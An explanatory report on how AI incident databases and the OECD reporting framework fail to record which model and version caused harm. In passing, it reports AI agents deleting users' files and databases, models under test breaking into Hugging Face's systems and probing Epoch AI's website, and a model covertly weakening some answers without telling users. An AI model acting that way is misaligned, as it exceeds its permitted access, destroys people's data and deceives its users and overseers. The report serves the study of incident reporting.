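# Missing model identity and version data in AI incident reports

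## What an incident record contains and what identifies a model

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or comes close to doing so. For example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, or a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot made up. Several organisations collect such events in public databases so that others can learn from them, much as aviation bodies collect crashes and near misses. To tell from these records whether a new kind of AI model causes more harm than earlier ones, someone would have to be able to sort the incidents by model. Most records name the organisation that used the AI, the sector and the harm. Few name the underlying model, fewer give its version, and almost none describe how the developer trained it.

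### Who writes the record

An incident record is the structured entry that a database or an authority keeps about one event, separate from the articles, court filings or forms it is based on. In the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, each source document is called a "report". Many reports can belong to one numbered incident, and editors write the incident's title, date and short description. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires evidence that an AI capability helped to produce the harm, but allows an entry even when nobody knows the exact model.

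The other large collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial feed into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. Its entries have labels for industry, affected group, type of harm, business function, degree of autonomy and task, but not for the model. One entry from November 2026 concerns a law professor whose AI assistant deleted a year of lecture notes during a routine edit; the professor later recovered the files. The labels place the event in education, with a consumer as the victim and property as the harm. The entry lists the technology as Claude and the developer as Anthropic, which sells several models under the Claude name, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

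Both collections rely mainly on journalism, which limits what they can record about a model. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors said they came across them while reading. If the journalist wrote only "ChatGPT", the editor has no version to record, and researchers who reuse the record lack it too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by type of output, victim, harm and cause of failure, but not by model. They noted that public data did not let them examine a system's components.

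People closer to the event know more. A user sees the product's name and sometimes a label naming the model, and can take a screenshot. The deployer, who put the system to use where the harm occurred, has a contract with a supplier and may have logs of which model its software requested. The developer, who built or trained the technology, can normally tell which version produced an answer if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Only the developer knows in full how it trained that version. An authority knows what the law lets it demand, but may never publish it.

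A victim who is none of these has to trust someone else's account of which model was involved. In October 2026, AI agents that a safety-evaluation firm was testing attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The firm said the agents ran on publicly available models. Epoch AI did not name any model in its incident report because it had not verified which ones were involved.

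### From the developer down to the settings

An incident report can identify a model at several levels, each narrower than the last. The broadest is the developer, such as OpenAI. The next is the product name, which is the brand the user sees, such as ChatGPT. A model family is a group of related models that share a name, such as GPT-6. A model version is one fixed state of one model, usually a dated release, whose weights (the numbers set during training) no longer change. A working AI system combines a model version with hidden instructions on how to behave, tools such as search and file access, and settings such as filters on its answers and the time allowed for each question.

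A product name can cover several models at once. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats began using GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans, while the "Pro" reasoning option kept using GPT-6 Astra. A newspaper story about advice from "ChatGPT" that November could therefore refer to any of at least three models.

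The product name also stays the same when the model behind it is replaced. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Switches Default Model to GPT-4.1 Mini for All Users* (2025) described one such replacement and added that Apple's assistant Siri, which can pass questions to ChatGPT, would presumably switch as well. Siri's users saw no change of name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Someone who reopens one of these conversations to find out which model gave a harmful answer in February may therefore be getting replies from a newer model.

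Even a model's name and number do not always identify its version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to make its answers shorter and easier to read, but kept the name. In June 2025 it released a new snapshot of o4-mini and withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A user harmed by that snapshot could at best have reported "o4-mini", which was also the name of the versions before and after it.

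Versions that share a name can behave very differently. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for three versions on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave a desirable answer about 40% of the time until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October. The estimates are rough because OpenAI gave some of the figures only as charts or relative changes. Still, the name ChatGPT covers all three periods, and the name GPT-5 covers the last two.

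An incident record can give the correct model version and still miss changes to the settings and instructions the model runs with. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its two lower settings. The change unintentionally cut the time at the "Extended" setting too, which people choose for harder questions, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, users who picked the same model and setting as before got less reasoning. Later in January, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to give the model a more conversational personality.

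### Services that choose among models

Many services no longer tie a conversation to one model. A router, software that inspects each message and picks a model for it, may send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower one. OpenAI built GPT-5 in ChatGPT around such switching in 2025. That September it began testing a router for emotional and sensitive topics. Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model when the user asks (reproduced in Willison, 2025), though few people in distress will think to ask. By the spring of 2026 users could choose a model from a menu, and The Decoder reported that one of the options was "Latest". The model behind that option changes with each release, so the user's choice does not by itself identify the model.

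Routing also serves as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* tells users that some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model. When a request to one of its stronger Fable models is blocked, Anthropic re-runs it on an Opus model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If someone copies that label into the incident record, it is close to ideal evidence of which model answered.

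Anthropic was less open when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in a 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised after protests. WinBuzzer (2026) described the targets as suspected attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and reported that such requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that independent testers could not readily tell whether the stronger model or a lesser one was answering under the Fable 5 name.

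The model behind an answer is harder to identify when another company has built a product on it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows programmers how to detect a blocked request and have Opus 4.8 answer it. The company that builds the product can see the substitution in its own data, but its customers can see it only if the company decides to show them.

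Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights, which anyone can run or alter. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to customise a model and run it on their own or a hosting provider's machines. Customising often means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so a fine-tuned copy is a new version, and the company that made it can call it anything. The original developer may not know the copy exists. If the copy does harm, the fault could lie in the original or in the later training, and an investigator needs to identify both models to compare the copy with others fine-tuned from the same original.

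### A shop's chatbot

A hypothetical example shows what happens to these layers when an incident is entered into a database. A chain of hardware shops has a chatbot called Ask Penny on its website. In March, a customer asks how to clear a blocked drain. Ask Penny recommends one cleaning product and then a second. The two react and give off toxic gas, and the customer spends a night in hospital. A local newspaper runs the story, and an editor uses it to create a database entry, filed under the deployer, the sector and the harm.

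| Layer | In the invented event | Who could supply it | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The hardware chain | Anyone | Yes |
| Developer | An AI company whose model the chain's software supplier rents | Supplier | Only if the newspaper found out |
| Product name | Ask Penny | Customer | Perhaps, in the description |
| Model family | "Larch 4" | Supplier | No |
| Model version | Larch 4 Small, release of 3 March | Supplier's logs, developer | No |
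| Routing | Short questions go to the small model | Supplier | No |
| Instructions, tools, settings | "Always suggest items in stock"; catalogue search; no safety filter | Chain and supplier | No |
| Training method | Learning from customers' ratings of answers | Developer | No |

The entry is still useful for counting injuries that involve shop chatbots, or for checking whether this chain has had trouble before. But suppose the supplier's software always requests the newest release of Larch 4, so the model changed on 3 March without any action by the chain. A week later, an insurance company's pet-care assistant, from another supplier but on the same release, tells an owner to give a dog a dangerous dose of painkiller. The database now has two entries with different deployers, sectors and victims, and no common term that would bring them up in one search. With a version field, an analyst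 could find both entries and at least ask the developer about the release.

The model version might not explain the advice. Perhaps the hardware chain had added the line about items in stock that same morning, and the earlier release would have given the same advice. The version field would help narrow down the cause but not establish it. If the supplier had been running its own fine-tuned copy of an open model, the original model's developer would have had no log to check.

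### Capability, use and reporting

A capability-linked trend is a change in the rate or kind of incidents that follows from models becoming more capable. Wider use and more reporting can also raise incident counts. If three times as many shops install chatbots, injuries may triple even though the models haven't changed. If newspapers take more interest in chatbots, recorded injuries may rise while actual ones stay level. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on separating these causes, because a raw count mixes the readiness to report, the amount of use (which they call exposure) and the harm per use. They estimate that chatbot failures in US conversations about self-harm rose about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the conversations themselves roughly tripled, which would mean that failures per conversation fell.

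A change in harm per use would still not show a link to capability. Harm could rise with no gain in capability if a developer trained a model to agree with its users too readily, or if a deployer removed a filter. Greater capability can also reduce some harms and increase others. A better model should make fewer mistakes about drain cleaner, but once it can also act on a person's files, it can delete a year of lecture notes, which a model that only writes text cannot do. To tell these effects apart, an analyst needs the version behind each incident, a measure of that version's capability, and an estimate of how much people used it.

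The public collections of AI incidents are large. In the spring of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. By 12 November, about seven months later, the OECD's combined total had risen 30% to about 18,935. On 16 November, the newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's home page had numbers as high as 1828, though the numbering runs slightly ahead of the true count. The two collections' totals are not comparable, because the OECD's software can split one event into several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart, and its hazards include items such as a forecast of job losses in Germany.

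That database is also growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next roundup (2026) listed 108 for the following three months, and the August 2026 roundup listed 148 for May to July. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading the clusters in a batch as measures of how often harm occurred, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more dangerous. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of manipulated media around the country's election, started reading the local press, and worked backwards through the older cases.

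## How the AI Incident Database names the systems involved

Sorting the AI Incident Database by model depends on what its editors enter in each record and where. Version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, puts models in the same place as products, vehicles, websites and broad classes such as "chatbots". The guide provides no separate field for a model's version or for how its developer trained it.

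### Four fields and one list of names

Besides its title, date and short description, each incident has four fields for tags.

| Field | What editors enter |
|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever chose, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the event |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | The people, groups, institutions or interests that suffered the harm or nearly did |
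| Implicated systems | The products, models, classes of system, vehicles, platforms and workflows involved |

All four fields draw on one shared entity registry. An entity can be a company, a court, a group of people, a product or a model, and its role in an incident depends on the field it appears in. The registry does not distinguish products from models. The guide's example of an entity is "a model such as ChatGPT", although ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models.

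Editors pair each specific tag with a broader one when the sources support both. "Waymo Driver" goes with "automated driving systems", and "ChatGPT" with "large language models" and "chatbots". If nobody has identified the tool, editors use only the broader tag. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an incident in which an "AI medical scribe" added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's file. The incident's title named the patient but not the product. Broader tags let a researcher collect every incident involving a medical scribe or a chatbot, but they group a chatbot from 2023 with one from 2026.

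The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a well-documented record, describes how an AI agent deleted most of the files in investor Matt Shumer's home directory during a clean-up task in July 2026. The systems field has seven tags. One is a product (OpenAI Codex, a coding tool), one is a model (GPT-5.6 Sol), and the other five are classes of system. The field doesn't show which tags are which, or that Codex was running GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who follows AI can work this out, but a program that counts incidents by model would need a separate list of models to compare the tags with. The agent was also in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra, which could matter as much as the model but appears only in the free-text description.

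The lack of structure matters more when several companies contributed to the system. In incident 1469, the AI Incident Database describes an agent that deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS. The developer field lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic, and the systems field includes Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trained the model and Anysphere built Cursor, the coding tool that used it, but the developer field gives all three names the same role. Editors could link each model to its developer by recording an explicit relation between the two entities, but the guide contains no instruction to do so.

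An editor who knows the exact version could write it in the description or the optional editor's note, or create a new tag for it. Editors might later merge that tag into another, because they are supposed to keep one tag per real-world entity and merge duplicates. They cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor list distinctions that a merge must preserve, such as those between a company and its product or a platform and its feature, but the list does not include versions of the same model. A careful editor might still keep the versions separate because the difference is real, while another might consider the date in the name unnecessary and merge them.

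Merging and retagging can also make a model easier to find. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database's registry still had an entity called *ChatGPT 4o*, attached to one incident about Russian disinformation and another about a cloned brokerage website. By December, both incidents appeared under GPT-4o. The change probably raised the count for GPT-4o by two without any new incident. This is why Atherton and McGregor advise researchers who count entities to note the date they accessed the data.

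### Gaps that the editors leave on purpose

Editors must not name a developer that the sources do not establish. The guide forbids guessing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from a law firm's list of clients, the look of an image or a company's market share. The rule leaves many developer fields without a company's name, especially where lawyers have not disclosed which tool made up their citations. Guessing would be worse for anyone looking for trends. If editors attributed every unnamed chatbot to the market leader, the leader's incident count would rise with its market share, and analysts would mistake the editors' assumption for a finding.

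A second rule eliminates tags such as "Unknown". When a name is missing, the editor uses an informative class, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", or leaves the specific name out. Atherton and McGregor give high priority to removing the old placeholders because they distort totals and convey no information. The drawback is that a model tag may be missing because the sources did not identify the model, because the editor overlooked it, or because the record dates from before editors tagged systems consistently. The guide includes a ready-made note for incidents whose "specific model or developer has not been publicly identified", but notes are optional.

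Old records also have to meet a lower standard than new ones. A new incident should have both a specific system and a class whenever the evidence supports them. An editor who corrects an old record for some other reason does not have to research its systems. Editors fill in missing systems when the evidence is already clear, when the systems field is relevant to the correction, or as part of a planned audit. The guide's suggested order for audits puts sparse system tags fifth out of six, ahead only of capitalization and punctuation.

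This is a sensible way to use editors' time, but it affects trends. If editors tag models more consistently in new records than in old ones, the number of incidents tagged with a model will rise even if models cause no more harm than before. An analyst would have to check how the share of tagged records changed before interpreting the increase.

Some older records name the model or product, but in the wrong field. On the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page, the product appears in all four roles. It is listed as a harmed party in a phishing campaign that imitated its subscription emails, and as the developer in the case of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing invented cases. It is also listed as the deployer of a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and as an implicated system in the planning of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The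 database's *GPT-4* page lists the model as a deployer in an incident about "AI boyfriend" role-play. Under the current guide, product and model tags generally belong in the systems field. Until editors move the misplaced ones, someone who searches only that field can miss incidents, including several of ChatGPT's early ones.

### Twelve records compared

The table below lists the model information in the titles, descriptions or tags of twelve records involving language models. These records are examples and can't be used to make estimates about the whole database. Eleven of them appear on the database's pages for ChatGPT, GPT-4o or OpenAI's language models, so the table over-represents OpenAI and records that identify a model.

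| Incident | Event | Developer | Product | Model | Dated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 | Lawsuit over private data used in training | OpenAI | ChatGPT, DALL-E | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | None |
| 729 | Spam phrases in a model's Chinese vocabulary | OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | None |
| 968 | Chatbots repeat Russian disinformation | Ten companies | Ten chatbots | GPT-4o only | None |
| 1103 | Tool misjudges US veterans' contracts | Government efficiency department and an engineer | "Munchable" | None ("OpenAI large language models") | None |
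| 1192 | Death of a 16-year-old | OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | None |
| 1375 | School shooting in British Columbia | OpenAI | ChatGPT | None | None |
| 1469 | Agent deletes PocketOS data | Cursor, Anysphere, Anthropic | Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| 1479 | Generated image used in false police reports | OpenAI | ChatGPT | None | None |
| 1569 | Suicide attempt in California | OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | None |
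| 1671 | Agent deletes an investor's files | OpenAI | Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 1672 | Agent deletes an engineer's database | OpenAI | Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 1783 | Death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon | OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | None |

Nine of the twelve records identify at least one model. None has a dated version or a tag for how the developer trained the model. Even a name as specific as Claude Opus 4.6 may refer to more than one version.

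Three records do not identify the specific model. Two of them, on the British Columbia shooting and the false police reports, have the tags "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI large language models". The second tag adds little to the first, since ChatGPT is well known as an OpenAI product. It is more useful in the third record, on the contract-review tool, because it at least identifies the company behind the model. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI large language models* page also includes a July 2026 incident in which models being tested for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the account came from OpenAI itself, the incident's title refers only to "OpenAI Models".

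Incident 968 shows how uneven tagging can distort a comparison of models. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. The record lists all ten chatbots but names a specific model, GPT-4o, only for OpenAI's. A count by model would therefore add one incident for GPT-4o and none for the models behind the other nine chatbots.

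In December 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page listed the model as an implicated system in at least ten incidents. They include several deaths and the cases of a pastor whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism and a Danish tenant who lost his home after allegedly following its advice to withhold rent. The count depends on harm and how widely the model was used, but also on how often the sources identified it. At least four of the ten incidents involve lawsuits, and lawyers suing over a chatbot have more reason than most reporters to find out which model it ran on. Atherton and McGregor warn that an entity's count may also depend on the range of a company's products, past overtagging or a later clean-up.

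When a report omits the version, an analyst may be able to work it out by comparing the incident date with the developer's release notes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026) is dated 28 March 2025, when Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, took a non-fatal overdose after a long exchange with GPT-4o. He had spent weeks discussing religious delusions with the chatbot, so more than one version may have answered him. When editors cannot establish when an event happened, they may use the date of the lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the source's publication. If they had used the lawsuit date here, 1 July 2026, the analyst would have looked up the version ChatGPT was running fifteen months after the overdose.

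Researchers can also search the full text of the sources. Editors preserve the substance of each report, so a search can find a version given in a court filing or an engineer's account even though no tag exists for it. Where the sources don't give a version, Atherton and McGregor caution researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026, because a product can change substantially under one brand name.

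### Why unknown systems cannot form groups

A popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in the same way, too many for editors to write a record for each. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed grouping such repeats as variants. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. In their example, if facial recognition software at a checkpoint misidentifies one person and later another, the second event becomes a variant of the first. They expected text and image generators, such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, to produce many more variants.

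Variants also differ from other incidents in the evidence they need. According to the AI Incident Database, a variant doesn't have to have been reported elsewhere first. A user could submit one directly, perhaps with a screenshot of the model's label, without waiting for a journalist to cover it. McGregor and colleagues hoped to build large collections of harm-producing inputs that developers could use in safety tests. The version matters a great deal for that purpose, because a tester who runs the same input on a newer model cannot tell whether the original fault was real or the developer has since fixed it.

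An editor can call two events variants only after establishing that they involved the same system. If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor advise a looser "related incident" link, which does not imply a common cause. In the invented case of the shop's chatbot and the pet-care assistant, neither newspaper knew that both ran on Larch 4, so the editor would have no grounds to call the two poisonings variants.

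Even the model's name might not be enough to tell whether two incidents involve the same system. The guide defines an AI system to include interfaces, tools, data and the people who operate it, so two products built on one model could count as different systems. The definition of a variant also doesn't specify whether ChatGPT is the same system before and after an update.

Editors may keep similar events apart for other reasons, such as preserving distinct people, places or responses. Three days after Shumer reported losing his files, a software engineer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a production database. The editors kept the two as separate incidents and linked them as similar. Both records have tags for Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a researcher can still collect them with one search for the model.

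McGregor and colleagues also designed an identifier for a future in which several databases share data. It consists of a code for the organisation that assigned the number, then the incident number, then the variant number. It identifies the event but contains no information about the model.

### Classifications added afterwards

Researchers have added further labels to the incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent sets of labels, or taxonomies. At the time, each covered fewer than a third of the database's more than 750 incidents.

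Annotators applied the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to 214 incidents. The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, and actual harm from near misses. It also covers details of the AI system, the sector and the setting, but its main purpose is to classify harm consistently. Annotators still sometimes disagreed, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. The taxonomy can help researchers find comparable injuries, but they can't use it to identify a model that the underlying articles left out.

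The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covered 188 incidents, comes closer to identifying the technical cause. Annotators record what the system was meant to do, what methods it used and what technical fault may have led to the harm. They mark each label "known" when the facts support it or "potential" when it is an expert's judgement about what is likely. They also keep the passages they relied on and their reasons, so others can revise the label later.

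The difference between the two marks matters to anyone who wants to connect harm with training. A "potential" fault is experts' hypothesis about how a kind of system tends to fail, and even a hundred such labels would not confirm that any particular model had the fault. Paeth and colleagues also found the taxonomy hard to apply to long-running incidents, because the developer may have replaced the model or added safeguards during the incident. The taxonomy also fits poorly when someone deliberately uses a working system to do harm, as with many deepfakes, because there may be no technical fault to record.

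A third set of labels comes from the *AI Incident Tracker* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which classifies each incident in the database by the cause and type of risk. The tracker also scores the severity of the harm in ten categories, rates the quality of the information behind the classification, and includes the alleged entities from the database. These labels could show whether severe incidents are becoming more common, or whether one type of risk is growing faster than others. MIT does not list model or version among the tracker's categories, so the labels could not show which models accounted for the change.

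### What researchers count instead

Published analyses tend to group incidents by the fields that most records have. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded in March 2025. It sorts the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same organisation. It also defines eight overlapping categories of victim, including users, employees, prominent people and members of the public.

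Richards and colleagues used these groups to study how institutions react. Incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer often drew few or no formal responses. Those with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the strongest demands for action and new laws. The researchers didn't need to know the model's name for either finding. They chose this approach because they accepted the criticism that media reports contain too little technical detail for developers to learn how to avoid the same failure.

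In 2022 the researcher Carl Macrae studied the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and identified twenty-four sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation behind it. Macrae could draw on public reports by official investigators, which most incidents in the AI Incident Database do not have. The database's editors have tried to obtain similar detail by recording public responses from developers and deployers, but according to Richards and colleagues, only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began had such a response.

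MIT also groups incidents by developer. In an earlier version of its tracker, MIT could not identify the developer in almost half of the incidents. Among incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers since 2015, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%. Incidents linked to OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022. A count by developer cannot show how much of that rise came from more capable models and how much from wider use or press attention.

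### The case for public sources

The database relies on public sources because its editors have little else. When McGregor, who founded it, began work in 2018, he expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concluded that this had not happened as he had hoped, and put much of the blame on legal liability. A company that writes down how its AI harmed someone may have to hand the document to that person's lawyers. He pointed to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, and to about two thousand similar lawsuits still pending. Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which he calls "incident analogues", but they rarely label them as harm.

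Governments could require more information, but McGregor expects strong resistance to any public collection that increases the liability of powerful companies. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they already have experience of sharing data. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor (2026) added that governments have a direct interest in collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions because they use so much AI themselves. As deployers, they could also ask their suppliers which models they are using.

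Readers can check public sources. Atherton and McGregor want at least one source that clearly supports the event, and they prefer one that is free to read. An anonymous tip that a particular version caused an injury might be correct, but readers could not verify it and the company could not easily contest it.

Paeth and colleagues add that mandatory reporting would not fill every gap. Some facts are unavailable only to outsiders, such as which model a company's software requested. Others may be unavailable to anyone because nobody kept adequate logs, someone destroyed them, or a customer had altered the system in ways its developer never saw. They still think incidents can be investigated, since aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with incomplete evidence. A required version field would therefore need a way to record that the version is unknown, and why.

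Lawsuits make companies reluctant to document harm, but they also make some model names public. The record of Michael Lines's overdose has only one report attached, a Reuters article about his lawsuit. The editors took the date, the account of the conversation and the reference to GPT-4o from his complaint.

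## What the common reporting forms ask about the model

Unlike a database built on news stories, which can record only what journalists found out, a reporting form can collect model details from someone who was there or from the company that supplied the system. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out such a form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It has 29 items, called criteria, and governments can use it for compulsory or voluntary reporting. Criterion 8 is the name and version of the AI system, but filling it in is optional.

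### Seven compulsory answers

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title (criterion 1)
- a description of the incident (2)
- how the AI system is related to the incident (3)
- who is submitting the report (4)
- supporting material (7)
- severity (10)
- type of harm (11)

None of these identifies the system, though the description or an attached article may name it. The date of the incident is also optional, so a report can meet every requirement and still leave an analyst unable to look up which version was running at the time.

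Under Criterion 3, the submitter has to say whether the system was a direct cause, was a contributing factor or failed to act, or whether the problem lay in misuse, human error or a breach of the law. This is harder than naming the system. In the hypothetical case of the hardware chain's chatbot, the poisoned customer would have to decide what part the chatbot played but would not have to name it.

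### The questions that touch the model

Six of the optional criteria bear on which model was involved or what part it played.

| Criterion | Form of answer | What an analyst could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Name and version of the system or product | Free text | A name, and perhaps a version |
| 9. Organisation that developed or deployed the system | Free text | Companies, with their roles possibly mixed |
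| 21. Link to training data | Checkbox, short explanation | Whether the submitter blames the data |
| 22. Link to the AI model | Checkbox, short explanation | Whether the submitter blames the model |
| 23. Usage rights | Choice from a list | Licence terms, such as fee-based or open source |
| 24. Link to several AI systems interacting | Checkbox, short explanation | Whether more than one system played a part |

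Criterion 8 concerns the system or product, not the model inside it. "Ask Penny 2.3" would be a complete answer, even though the chatbot's version number may stay the same when its supplier switches to a new release of Larch 4. The criterion also provides only one text field for both name and version, however many systems were involved.

An empty checkbox beside criterion 22 could mean that the model was not at fault, that the submitter skipped the question, or that the submitter didn't know whether the model was at fault, which most users would have no way to find out. A ticked box records an opinion that the model contributed, but not which model it was. No criterion covers how the developer trained the model, though a developer who had traced the fault to a training method could explain this in the short answer.

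If the submitter selects an open-source licence under usage rights, an investigator knows that the system may have run on machines other than the original developer's, and that the developer may hold no logs.

The form's closest measure of exposure (the amount of use) is criterion 20, breadth of deployment, which has four categories ranging from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. ChatGPT would have been in the top category in both 2023 and 2026, regardless of how much its use had grown in between.

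### How 88 candidates became 29

Perset and colleagues began with four existing schemes: the OECD's system for classifying AI, the AI Incident Database with its two main taxonomies, the OECD's portal for product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They drew 88 candidate criteria from these and sorted them into eight groups.

Ten criteria were kept because they appeared in at least three of the four schemes. Another nineteen were added because they were judged to supply relevant information that the first ten left out. According to OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also shaped the choice of criteria.

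| Group | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 |
| Details of harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The final form keeps 4 of the 25 criteria in the data and model groups (16%), compared with 40% of those in the other groups. The harm group also lost most of its criteria, but two of the four that remain are mandatory. The name and version field is in the metadata group, so the cuts to the model group did not remove it, but they did remove some context that would have helped analysts interpret it. The original model group covered the type of model and whether it could change before or after deployment, and neither has its own criterion in the final form. An analyst who saw that a model could change would have known that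 one name might cover several versions.

The three-out-of-four rule favoured facts that existing schemes already collected. The recall portal covers consumer products in general, so there is no reason for it to describe an AI model. The OECD's monitor records severity, country and related AI principles, but has no label for the model. A question specific to AI models therefore had little chance of appearing in three schemes and had to be added separately. Two of the four schemes rely largely on the press, so the rule also led the form to leave out some of what the press leaves out, although the people it is meant for may know more.

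Those omissions can persist in the monitor. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes each entry's summary and labels from three news articles when the entry is created. If a lawsuit reveals the name of the model involved in the incident a year later, the article about it will probably become a separate entry, and the original labels will not change. The OECD is more precise about its own tools. GPT-4o mini first filters the news, GPT-4o checks the result, and o3-mini writes the labels.

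Analysts can still use the monitor to see which subjects attract attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. As with MIT's risk labels, analysts cannot use the themes to link a growing share to particular models.

### Why the form is short

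The OECD wanted a form that anyone in any country could complete, with enough structure that others could compare the results. Perset and colleagues argue that a small compulsory core makes reporting easier, while the optional criteria let people who know more add detail. They expect some authorities to make further criteria mandatory, or to put additional questions to "specific actors with privileged access".

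This is a good reason not to require a model version from a dog owner, but a weaker one for letting a developer leave the field blank. Under criterion 4, submitters already state whether they work for the organisation that developed or provided the system. The framework permits, but does not propose, an online form that requires the version from those who do and leaves it optional for everyone else.

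### Five answers for one model

Even when people fill in criterion 8, their answers may not match. Suppose five people each report a different incident involving the same invented release, Larch 4 Small from 3 March. The middle column of the table shows what each might write in the free-text field. The right-hand column shows what each could select from a controlled list, a fixed set of names that somebody maintains.

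| Who reports | Free text | Controlled list |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of the hardware chain | Ask Penny | Product: Ask Penny. Model unknown |
| Dog owner | Pet helper in my insurance app, v6.2 | Product: insurance app. Model unknown |
| Software supplier to a garden centre | larch-4-small-latest | Larch 4 Small, 3 March |
| Journalist writing about a travel agent | Larch 4 | Larch 4 family. Version unknown |
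| Employee of Larch's developer | Larch 4 Small (3/3) | Larch 4 Small, 3 March |

A search for "Larch 4 Small" finds only the last report. If the search ignores hyphens, it also finds the supplier's report, but the analyst still has to work out from the incident date which release "latest" meant. A search for "Larch 4" also finds the journalist's report, along with every report about the larger Larch 4 models. No search for Larch will find the first two reports. The version number the dog owner gave is the app's.

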